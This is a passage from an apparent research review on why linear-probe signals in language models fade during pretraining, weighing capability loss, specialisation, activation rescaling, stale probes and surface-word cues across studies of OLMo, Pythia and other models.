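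If m is 100, the shared tokens matter far more than the ID. A red circle moves towards its own label, and half as strongly towards red square, red triangle, red star and blue circle. A red square moves towards many of the same labels, so the two become similar. This happens because a token for "red" appears in hundreds of examples and receives an update from each, while an ID receives an update from only one.

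This similarity later keeps the loss from reaching its minimum. The loss is lowest when each example points exactly at its own label's vector, and the label vectors form an ETF, so the examples must end up forming one too. The result depends on scaling the vectors to length 1, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a stand-in for the normalisation in a transformer's last layer. Without that scaling, the simplified model keeps its semantic structure even at the end of training.

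In the simplified model, the collapse also depends on memorisation. Adding one of two colour vectors to one of four shape vectors gives combinations that span at most five dimensions, but an ETF with eight corners needs seven. The individual ID vectors must supply the remaining dimensions, and they are useless for an example with a new ID. A transformer does not have this limit because its layers can combine colour and shape in more complicated ways, so it could reach the collapsed state either by learning the rule or by memorising 800 IDs.

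A test on new IDs would distinguish these possibilities, but Zhao and colleagues report no task accuracy on either training or held-out examples. They measured all the similarities on the training inputs and left the connection with generalisation to future work. Their results show that semantic structure can fade while a model is still reducing its training loss, but not that the model kept the ability to label new examples, which specialisation requires.

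### What a probe would read after the collapse

The two ideal arrangements determine what a linear probe for colour would find, although Zhao and colleagues did not train any probes. Suppose all vectors have length 1. In the semantic arrangement, each vector is an equal mixture of a colour direction and a shape direction, and all these directions are at right angles to one another. In the collapsed arrangement, the vectors for the eight labels form an equiangular tight frame (ETF).

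| Reading from a colour probe | Semantic arrangement | Collapsed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all eight labels used in fitting | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between the red and blue groups | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy on stars, after fitting on the other shapes | 100% | Chance |

The probe keeps its accuracy because a flat boundary can separate any four corners of the ETF from the other four. The gap between the groups shrinks by a quarter, so the margin falls. The last row shows a much larger change. In the semantic arrangement, the difference between red and blue is the same for every shape, so a probe fitted without stars still works on stars. After the collapse, a probe fitted the same way gives red and blue stars the same score.

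So whether the signal fades depends on how a researcher tests the probe. The first two rows resemble the pattern in OpenCoder, where accuracy stayed at its ceiling while the median margin fell by about a tenth. Accuracy also reached its ceiling when Wilam tried a harder contrast between two roles of the same token. Neural collapse or a change in the scale of the activations could explain the smaller margin.

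Natural text also differs from the toy language in ways that should make collapse less complete. The toy models were trained on the same examples 10,000 times, whereas language models usually train on most of their text once. Short contexts recur in real corpora, but with different continuations, so their targets are not one-hot. Some tokens are also far more common than others. Finally, the theory assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are labels. A language model's vocabulary is usually far larger than the width of its vectors, so its tokens cannot form an exact ETF.

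The toy models kept some of their semantic structure outside the final layer. In the colour-and-shape language, this structure could remain visible in earlier and middle layers while the final layer collapsed. The separation between layers was less clear in the other two languages, where the upper layers often carried both semantic and label-only structure. A probe on the final layer alone could still make it seem that a model had discarded information it was using in other layers.

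### Information that moves to other layers

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer found something similar in an older study of a real model, *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022). They retrained XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter model that learns to fill in missing words in 100 languages. They saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million training steps and fitted new linear probes at each one to predict parts of speech, the grammatical links between words, and whether one sentence follows from another.

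The final layer reached high accuracy early on most of these tasks, but for many languages its accuracy had fallen by the last checkpoint. Over the same period, the model got better at predicting missing characters in validation text in every language. Probing the other layers showed that much of the information was still in the model. The best layer beat the final one by an average of 7.59 percentage points on naming the type of grammatical link and 2.93 points on sentence relations.

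Blevins and colleagues also calculated the average layer number, weighted by each layer's probe accuracy. In their 12-layer model, this average fell during training by up to 2.79 layers for grammatical links and 2.49 for sentence relations. The information had appeared in the upper layers first and then become more readable in lower ones.

This is good evidence that a falling signal in one layer need not mean a loss for the whole model, but weaker evidence that the model kept its abilities. The model could predict better on average while getting worse at some particular use of grammar, just as the pronoun rule in *Natural Ungrokking* collapsed without the training loss showing it. Blevins and colleagues describe the final layer as forgetting, and suggest that the model had too little capacity for so many languages. If they are right, the final layer lost some linguistic detail for lack of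 room, which is less benign than finding a better way to reach the answer.

A year later, in *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed nine tasks through two million training steps of the MultiBERTs, with five random seeds. Like van der Wal and colleagues, they used probes that read a learned mixture of all layers. They also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the probe, including the bits that describe the probe itself. A shorter code means the model represents the property more consistently.

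Probe scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then levelled off or continued to climb slowly. The representations kept changing after that. Even near the end of training, the directions the probes used rotated by 5 to 20 degrees between consecutive checkpoints. Up to about step 500,000, the tasks also separated by layer. Topic became most readable in the lower layers, grammar in the middle layers, and sentiment and sentence relations in the higher layers.

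Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call this specialisation. The signal for parts of speech grew stronger as it happened, with the codelength continuing to shrink after the probe's score had stopped rising. So the representations in these models specialised without the fading that specialisation is supposed to explain. However, these results cover ordinary text. In the same models, the MultiBERTs, Anand and colleagues saw the signal for a word's class fall to chance when only the word's position revealed its class.

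### Specialised attention heads in OLMo-7B

Specialisation can also refer to the parts of the network that contribute to a prediction. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined how OLMo-7B recalls 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*. They traced which components contributed to each predicted token at 40 checkpoints, from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, and in the finished model. They classed a component as general if it contributed to more than a tenth of all tokens in the sentences. Other components could count as specialised in one type of answer, such as capital cities, or in the answer to a single fact.

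| Role of attention head | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specialised in one type of answer | 8 | 78 |
| Specialised in a single answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, out of 1,024 | 113 | 423 |

The late total also includes 13 heads that contribute mainly to names of subjects and answers. The number of general heads more than doubled, but their share of the active heads fell from 83 to 55 per cent because the model brought many previously inactive heads into use. This differs slightly from Hakimi and colleagues' summary, in which the model relies early on general components that later specialise.

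Individual heads often moved in the other direction. A general head had a 95 per cent chance of still being general at the next checkpoint. A head specialised in a single answer had only a 48 per cent chance of staying specialised in that way, and a 29 per cent chance of becoming inactive. Heads specialised in one type of answer were more likely to become general than to narrow to a single answer. The classification method partly explains this pattern, because a specialised head that starts to contribute more often will cross the threshold and count as general, even if it still performs the same function.

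The model became good at the task while its components were changing. It first named the correct place in 80 per cent of location questions after about 104 billion tokens, and the correct person in 80 per cent of name questions after about 293 billion. But the study did not use the kind of probe discussed here, so it cannot show whether the facts became harder to read from the activations.

Specialised heads also need not weaken a probe's signal. Suppose ten heads each add one tenth of a signal for "capital city" to the residual stream, and later a single head adds all of it. The sum is the same, so a probe on the residual stream gives the same reading. A probe on the output of one of the ten original heads would probably lose its signal, while a probe on the specialised head would gain one. Predicting whether the signal will fade requires knowing where the probe reads, what else the heads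 write in the same directions, and how many heads have specialised.

### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Changes in the overall shape of the representations might provide a more direct link. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented in 2025, measured how many directions the final-layer vectors use. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models and calculated the share of the total variance, p_i, along each principal direction. The effective rank is

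exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The effective rank is 100 if the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one direction.

While the training loss fell almost steadily, the effective rank collapsed during learning-rate warmup, expanded by a factor of two to three, and later contracted. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in the middle layers as well as the last. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. During the contraction, that match stopped improving or declined slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions made most of its gains.

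Representations can therefore contract while an ability grows, which removes one reason to interpret any contraction as damage. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* found a similar order on small, separate tasks, where the effective rank collapsed before the model learned the task. A linear probe could already extract the correct answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it, so the probe signal was not fading in that case.

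The contraction could still weaken some probes. It concentrates variance in the leading directions, but the model still depends on the others. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading directions, accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 0.838 to 0.225 in Pythia-1B and from 0.970 to 0.155 in OLMo-2-7B. Removing the leading directions had little effect. If the variance shrinks along a direction that encodes a property, a probe needs larger weights to read that property with the same confidence, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. The model's own later weights could adapt to the smaller scale. A signal could plausibly fade this way without a loss of ability, but Li and colleagues did not fit probes to test this, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

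The contraction is also not permanent, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion late in its run. The mathematical model that Li and colleagues use to explain the phases needs fewer dimensions than tokens, while neural collapse needs at least about as many dimensions as labels. Because these conditions differ, evidence of contraction in real language models does not confirm neural collapse.

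*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to a paired measurement. It compares an early OLMo checkpoint with the final one, using a score for how strongly activations in the residual stream separate knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks. It also trains a linear probe and a probe with a curved boundary to make the same distinction. The probe scores in the table are macro-F1, which averages a classification score over the classes.

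| Measurement | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on knowledge tasks | 0.283 | 0.585 |
| Accuracy on reasoning tasks | 0.279 | 0.460 |
| Separation score | 0.275 | 0.156 |
| Linear probe | 0.814 | 0.849 |
| Curved probe | 0.844 | 0.807 |

Performance improved greatly while the separation score fell by more than 40 per cent, as the specialisation argument predicts. But the linear probe got slightly better over the same period, so whether the signal appears to fade or strengthen across these checkpoints depends on the measure used. The training data also changed between the checkpoints being compared, and it is not clear that the model needs to tell the two kinds of task apart to solve either.

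### When specialisation narrows what a model can do

Specialisation is harmless only if the model keeps the ability outside the examples on which it improves. Narrowing is easiest to see when a model trains on restricted data. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied the fine-tuning of models that match images with text. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase of training on selected data after pretraining, so their results show what narrowing looks like but not how often it happens in pretraining.

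The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using four training methods. At each saved checkpoint, they tested whether the model could match an image to a description of its visible features that left out the name, such as "a bird with" followed by its markings. They call this behavioural test a probe. They then picked the checkpoint that was best at matching ImageNet pictures to class names, as a developer might when choosing a model to release, and checked whether performance on the descriptions had peaked earlier.

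| Images in the description test | Runs that peaked before the chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11 of 24 |
| New photographs, artwork and sketches of ImageNet classes | 40 of 72 |
| Separate bird and butterfly collections | 65 of 72 |

Of the 65 early peaks on birds and butterflies, 54 were followed by a loss of more than 0.5 percentage points by the chosen checkpoint. The median loss across all 65 was 1.35 points. Selection explains some of this, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the model's true ability, so later scores look like a decline. Each result also comes from a single training run. But the same selection applied to the ImageNet tests, where fewer than half the runs peaked early, so selection cannot easily explain why early peaks were so much more common on unfamiliar images.

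In a separate run on bird photographs, the model's accuracy at naming the 200 kinds of bird in its training set rose from 90.0 to 90.2 per cent between epochs 20 and 60. Over the same period, its accuracy at matching descriptions fell from 17.6 to 14.5 per cent on 348 kinds from another collection that were not in the training set. That accuracy was about 13.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so the model lost most of what it had gained but did not fall below its original level. A developer who tested only the kinds in the training set could have concluded that the model had specialised without losing any ability.

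A classifier on the images might have supported the same conclusion. When Onda and colleagues assigned each image to the class whose other images it most resembled, accuracy was about 88 to 91 per cent before fine-tuning, at the peak and at the chosen checkpoint. The image vectors still separated the classes, but those for unfamiliar birds had moved closer to the wrong descriptions than to the right ones.

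## The case that the measurement has changed

Attributing a faded probe signal to capability loss or specialisation assumes that the probe measured the same thing at both checkpoints, which may not be true. The activations may have shrunk, so that two equally separable classes give a smaller reading. A frozen probe may no longer match the way the model encodes the property. The probe may also have relied on particular words from the start, in which case its signal was never good evidence about the concept it was named after. Researchers can test for all three problems without knowing anything about the model's abilities, so these checks should come before any search for a cause inside the model.

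### Shrinking activations

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* contains the clearest example. It covers 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, or about 76 billion tokens. The main probe separates moral from neutral sentences in 240 pairs that differ by one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 0.94 by step 4,000 and then saturated near 0.95, so it could not reveal any change in the remaining 32,000 steps.

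The study therefore adds a second measure, critical noise. After fitting a probe f at one layer, it adds random noise ε to the test activations h and finds the lowest noise level at which accuracy A drops below 0.6, where chance is 0.5:

σ* = min { σ in S : A(f, h + ε) < 0.6 }, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The set S contains the levels 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A layer that stays above 0.6 at every level gets the maximum value. A high σ* should mean that the two classes are far apart, or that many directions carry the same information.

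| Training step | Mean accuracy | σ*, early layers | σ*, middle layers | σ*, late layers | σ*, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

On these figures, the model's encoding of moral words lost three quarters of its robustness. The overall fall began after step 10,000, when the model had trained on roughly 21 billion tokens. That is close to the compute-optimal amount for a billion-parameter model, so one could easily mistake the fall for an effect of extended pretraining.

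The fall disappeared when the study rescaled the activations. For each layer and checkpoint, it divided the activations by their root mean square (RMS), a measure of their typical size, then refitted the probe and repeated the noise test. The mean critical noise then rose from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. On a harder set of moral sentences, the rescaled value also rose, from 4.1 to 5.9, while the raw value fell from 6.6 to 1.8.

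A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe's scores for each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the two averages are d apart. With added noise of standard deviation σ,

AUROC = Φ( d / √(2(s² + σ²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2, s = 1 and σ = 1, the AUROC is 0.84. If every activation halves, d becomes 1 and s becomes 0.5, but the noise stays at 1 and the AUROC drops to 0.74. Without the noise it is 0.92 in both cases, because halving every score leaves their order unchanged. The classes overlap no more than before, but the same noise is now twice as large relative to the activations.

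The scale of the activations affects some probe measures and not others. A refitted probe with no penalty on large weights can cancel any rescaling, so its accuracy and AUROC should not change. Margins, noise tolerance and the accuracy of a frozen probe do depend on scale. A frozen probe is affected because shrinking the activations changes w · h but not the offset b, which can also make an alarm threshold unreliable. Researchers turn to margins and noise tolerance because accuracy has saturated, but a change of scale distorts both.

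The study is too lenient in recommending raw critical noise for all comparisons at one layer, including those between checkpoints. It treats scale as a problem for comparisons between layers. However, the raw values fell in the early, middle and late layers, and rescaling removed the overall decline, which implies that activations at the same layers changed size over time. Maruyama and Pace observed such a change directly across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At one fixed layer, the variance of the activations within each class shrank by several orders of magnitude over training, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

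The noise levels are also coarse. Neighbouring levels differ by a factor of about three, so a layer near a boundary can drop from 30 to 10 after a small change. The fall from 18.3 to 4.7 corresponds to only one or two such steps in a typical layer.

Some differences survive the correction. Another experiment compared models fine-tuned from an early checkpoint on different texts. The model trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" ended with lower critical noise than the one trained on fables and fairy tales, although probe accuracy was nearly the same (0.75 and 0.74). Its activations were also about 10 per cent smaller. Correcting for scale, with a more exact calculation in place of the coarse levels, removed about two thirds of the difference in critical noise, and the remainder was only just distinguishable from zero.

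Dividing a whole layer by one number can itself introduce an error. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a single dimension of the residual stream held 32 per cent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 59 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 1.4 per cent in OLMo-3. If the activations average zero and a dimension with 59 per cent of the variance doubles in size while the others stay the same, the RMS rises by 66 per cent. Dividing by it then shrinks every other dimension by 40 per cent, so a property stored in those dimensions would seem to fade even though it had not changed. Reblitz-Richardson recommends standardising each dimension separately, which stops one large dimension from setting the scale for the rest.

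### Frozen probes that no longer fit

A frozen probe can lose accuracy because the model has changed since the probe was fitted. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares frozen and refitted probes on a version of OLMo-3-7B during reinforcement learning that rewards successful code. The probes identify which of several items listed in a prompt belongs to a given name. Both started at 0.864 accuracy. By the last checkpoint, the frozen probe had fallen to 0.714 and the refitted one to 0.792.

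The frozen probe lost 0.150 and the refitted probe 0.072. The 0.078 gap shows that the frozen probe had gone stale, since a new linear probe could get more out of the later activations. The paper rightly warns against attributing 0.078 to a rotation of the representation and 0.072 to lost information. The two classes from the earlier calculation show why. They are 2 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no added noise.

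| Change in the model | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The direction that separates the classes turns by 60 degrees | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| An unrelated signal doubles the spread along the old direction, and the model keeps a clean copy of that signal elsewhere | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| The gap between the classes halves | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The direction turns by 60 degrees and the gap halves | 0.64 | 0.76 |

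Each probe gives the same reading under rotation as under interference, because a refitted probe can use the clean copy to subtract the unrelated signal. The gap between the probes therefore does not measure rotation. The losses are also not additive. In the last row the probes differ by 0.12, although the same rotation lowered the frozen probe's reading by 0.16 when nothing else changed.

The refitted probe can also lose accuracy without the model losing information. The model may now encode the property nonlinearly or in another layer, or the probe may have too few training examples to find the new direction. The decline in this case is also somewhat uncertain, since the paper elsewhere reports no detectable trend for a refitted probe in the same training run.

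Refitting a probe can even cause its signal to fall, because the new probe may use a different cue. Anand and colleagues trained their noun and adjective probes on ordinary text, where a word's identity and its position both reveal its class. A probe fitted at a late checkpoint could therefore rely on identity alone. It would then fail on their random-vector sentences even if the activations still encoded position. Training a probe directly on the random-vector sentences would show whether the activations had lost that information.

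In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often probes go stale. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, then changed the models and applied the same probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43 per cent. Across all the updates, drops this large occurred in 57 per cent of cases for the personal information probes and 8 per cent for the refusal probes.

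In 42 cases Duan also trained new probes on the updated models, and they recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels, which was to run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the frozen probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was generous, since a case counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the readings worse. The successful maps were fitted without labels, so they could not simply have learned the classification task, and the updated activations must still have contained the information.

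Both of these studies concern changes made after pretraining. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closer to the case of long pretraining, as it studies small transformers trained from scratch on artificial stories. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. A map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations restored their performance every time. Rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, and the rest required stretching or mixing some of the dimensions. That split was measured on three pairs of models, only one of which was an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same run, but it is direct evidence that probes do not go stale through rotation alone.

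Some probes, however, remain usable late into pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmark tasks. A probe trained on OLMo 3 at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. One trained on Apertus-8B at step 400,000 scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. A LoRA-based design dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, so durability depends on the probe as well as the model. Probes for a single concept may be more or less stable than these, which predict performance. Even post-training can leave a probe usable. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) could move probes for AI-written text between base models and their post-trained versions with little loss, as long as the probes read the tokens of the text itself.

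Maruyama and Pace also applied frozen probes across the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Probes for harmful requests fitted at steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked well throughout pretraining. A probe fitted before any training did badly on early checkpoints but reached a high AUROC on later ones. That probe could not have found a learned concept of harm, because the model's weights were still random when it was fitted. A frozen probe can therefore gain or lose signal for reasons that have little to do with the concept. In this case, the most likely reason is the vocabulary of the prompts.

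### Words mistaken for concepts

Maruyama and Pace took harmful prompts in seven categories from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. At a fixed layer, they used the line between the two groups' average activations as a linear probe. They refitted the probe at each checkpoint, and AUROCs were around 0.9 even near the start of training. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a probe can separate the prompts if certain words appear mainly in one group.

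One experiment used a language model to rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. AUROC at early checkpoints then dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but stayed near its ceiling for violence and privacy. Another experiment paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. The untrained model then scored near chance, and the signal rose during training, roughly as expected of a learned concept. When the harmless versions also had new phrasing, high early scores returned, so the probes could use sentence structure as well as words.

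Surface cues can give a probe high early scores and also make its signal fade later. Li and Subramani found that word identity tends to become harder to read as training continues. A harmfulness probe that mainly detects words would weaken for the same reason, even if the model's understanding of harm improved. Readings on the reworded test were also less stable, jumping suddenly at some checkpoints and when the training stage changed. A researcher who compared only two such checkpoints could report a fall that the full series would not support.

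An untrained model, like the one Wilam probed, is the simplest baseline for this problem, but a low score on it doesn't rule out word cues. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, the probe for moral words had an accuracy of only 0.59 on the untrained model, while a simple classifier that saw only which words occurred scored 0.86. The probe eventually reached 0.96 on the trained model, which is 0.37 above its score on the untrained model but only 0.10 above the word classifier.

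| Property | Accuracy from words alone | First step with probe accuracy of 0.70 | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral, one loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral or immoral, depending on context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The properties became readable in order of how well words alone could predict them. Accuracy also levels off at different values for different properties, and a plateau at 0.77 could be a limit of the model or of a probe that averages activations over the whole sentence.

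To detect memorisation, Li and Subramani used random labels, following the control task method that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always belong to class 2 and "run" to class 5. Because these labels follow no rule, a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If real-task accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.84 while control accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.60, selectivity rises from 0.20 to 0.24, and much of the fall in real-task accuracy could come from a reduced ability to memorise.

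Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a different test, because it leaves no consistent rule to memorise. Maruyama and Pace did this 20 times and got an average AUROC of 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But individual runs varied much more at later checkpoints, and some were far from 0.5. A single shuffled run is therefore a poor control late in training, when the activations are so strongly organised that a small accidental imbalance in the labels can line up with a real difference between the examples.

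The most demanding check tests a probe on kinds of sentence it was not trained on. The 200 context-dependent moral pairs in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* keep the main action constant and change its motive, target, consequence or circumstances. For example, someone gives bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, or a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. The study trained probes on three of these kinds of change and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. On the final model, average accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the classifier that used only words. Over the early checkpoints, this transfer accuracy rose from 0.55 to about 0.82 by step 9,000 and was 0.83 at step 36,000. So transfer accuracy, the best available evidence for the concept itself, did not weaken while raw critical noise was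 falling sharply.

This test rules out memorised words, but it does not quite establish the study's conclusion that the model works out the morality of an action from context. Many of the pairs contrast a pleasant word with an unpleasant one, such as "safe" and "hurt" or "innocent" and "guilty". A language model's activations can encode pleasantness even for words absent from the probe's training data, while the word-only classifier cannot represent any similarity between "safe" and "innocent". "Hungry" and "wealthy" are harder to explain this way, and accuracy was at least 0.80 on every construction. Pairs in which the pleasant word makes the action worse would show whether the probe detects morality or pleasantness.

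### Checks for a falling signal

| Possible artefact | Check | What a fall that remains could still mean |
|---|---|---|
| The activations changed size | Standardise each dimension at every checkpoint and refit the probe | The classes overlap more, or the probe uses a different cue |
| A frozen probe became stale | Refit the probe, or map the new activations onto the old ones without labels | The property is less readable in linear form, or has moved to another layer |
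| A refitted probe switched cues | Train and test on items where only the intended cue is available | The activations carry less of that cue, or carry it nonlinearly |
| The probe relied on words or sentence structure | Compare with an untrained model and a word-only classifier, and test on new constructions | A broader feature, such as pleasantness, has faded instead of the concept |
| The probe memorised its training words | Run a control task at every checkpoint | The real signal has weakened, for reasons still unknown |
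| A small change crossed a coarse threshold | Use finer steps, more checkpoints and several random seeds | The change is real but may be too small to matter |

A fall that remains after every check shows that the property has become harder to read with a linear probe in the layers and positions tested. It does not show that the model has lost an ability. For example, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with extra classifiers that rewarded it for keeping 64 common words readable from its activations, then removed the classifiers and continued ordinary training. The accuracy of newly fitted probes at identifying which of these words had occurred eight tokens earlier fell from 0.99 to 0.32 within 250 steps, and to 0.17 after 2,000. A comparison model trained without the extra classifiers scored 0.14. New text from the original training distribution gave almost the same result. But changing the activations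 that held this information had barely affected the model's behaviour, so there is little reason to think the model lost anything it had been using.

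## The case that a probe cannot show what the model uses

Dingeto's experiment raises a wider objection to using probes to track an ability. A probe learns to use anything in the activations that predicts a label, but the model's later layers learned to predict tokens and may use different information. Probe accuracy therefore measures only what can be decoded from the activations, and a rise or fall in accuracy does not establish whether the model has changed what it uses.

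Suppose the activations hold two copies of a property, and the later layers use only one of them. If training erases the unused copy, a probe that relied on it loses its signal while the model's output stays the same. If training instead makes the later layers stop using either copy, the model loses the ability but the probe's signal does not change.

### From the final state to the answer

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, by Ravulapalli and Chadha, puts the argument in terms of information. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final activation vector at the last position, S the scores (logits) that the model gives to the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. The model computes S from R and picks Ẑ from S. Calculation cannot add information about Z, so

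H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once we know X. It is zero when X determines Z. The information about Z lost between the final vector R and the scores S is H(Z | S) − H(Z | R).

Researchers often compare a probe on R with the model's answer Ẑ, and conclude from a gap that the model had the information and then lost it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let R equal Z. The model gives class zero a score of 0 and class one a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. Class zero always scores higher, so the model always answers 0 and is right half the time. A probe on R is right every time, including on all of the model's errors. But Z can also be recovered exactly from the score for class one. The uncertainty about Z is therefore 0 bits given R, 0 bits given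 the scores and 1 bit given Ẑ. The information is lost only when the model picks the highest score.

A probe can miss a change in ability, as a small variation on this example shows. If further training adds 1.5 to the score for class one, that score becomes −0.5 or 0.5, and the model answers every question correctly. The probe's accuracy is 100 per cent before and after. If training made the reverse change, the model would lose the ability but the probe signal would not fade. The cause would be a general preference for one answer, much like the preference for "he" in Li and Sreedhar's pronoun test.

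The inequality applies only to the candidates' scores. A model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the final vector has dimensions, so the vector can normally be recovered from the full set of scores. The output layer therefore rarely destroys information, but it can leave that information in the scores of tokens unrelated to the question.

### Decoding and repairing word pairs

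Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments test whether a model can keep track of which words are paired in a prompt. Each prompt lists several pairs of a noun and an action word, such as "river: carry", followed by a block of distracting tokens and a query like "The task for river is:". A program draws new pairs for every prompt, so nothing the model learned about rivers in pretraining will help. The model is correct if the right action word scores highest among 25 candidates. With six pairs in the prompt, picking one of the listed action words at random would succeed one time in six.

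Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found that a probe can often supply the right word when the model gives a wrong one. With eight word pairs in the prompt, the probe gave the right word for about 32 per cent of the models' errors, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random choice among the listed words. To check that the probe was not just picking out a recent word, they kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the query. The probe gave the new noun's partner about half the time, so it was reading something specific to the query.

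This gap between probe and output grew over pretraining. On 400 prompts, Pythia-1.4B made 330 errors at step 1,000, and the probe was right on 75 of them. At the last step, 143,000, the model made 272 errors and the probe was right on 225. By then the model had trained on about ten times the compute-optimal amount of text. The long run had made the pairs much easier to decode but had improved the model's answers far less.

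Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the model loses the information on the way to its output by comparing a decoder trained on the final vector with one trained on the 25 candidate scores. They used different wording for the training, validation and test prompts, and measured each decoder's log loss on the model's errors.

| Pythia-1.4B | Errors | Log loss: score decoder minus vector decoder | 95% interval | Accuracy, vector decoder | Accuracy, score decoder |
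|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Step 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0% | 18.1% |

A positive difference would suggest that the vector held information missing from the scores. The late difference was close to zero, and the early one strongly favoured the scores. The scores cannot contain more information than the vector that produced them, so the early result probably reflects overfitting. The vector decoder had many more parameters to fit than the score decoder but only 20 training examples for each word.

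The late result is also weak evidence that the scores kept all the information. Random choice among the six listed words would be right 17 per cent of the time, so neither decoder had found much information that could be lost. The far more successful probe described above read a layer selected at each checkpoint. In another analysis of the same model, accuracy at the best layer ended up 32 percentage points higher than at the final layer. This comparison does not show whether the model loses the information between those layers or stores it in a form that a linear decoder of the final vector cannot find.

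Steering tests more directly whether the decoded word can change the answer. For each error, the researchers added a vector to the residual stream at the end of the query. The vector pointed from the model's chosen word towards a target word and was half as long as the activation. The target was either the true answer or the probe's answer, and a control used a random vector of the same length.

| Model and step | Errors | Repaired with true target | Repaired with probe's target | Repaired with random direction |
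|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
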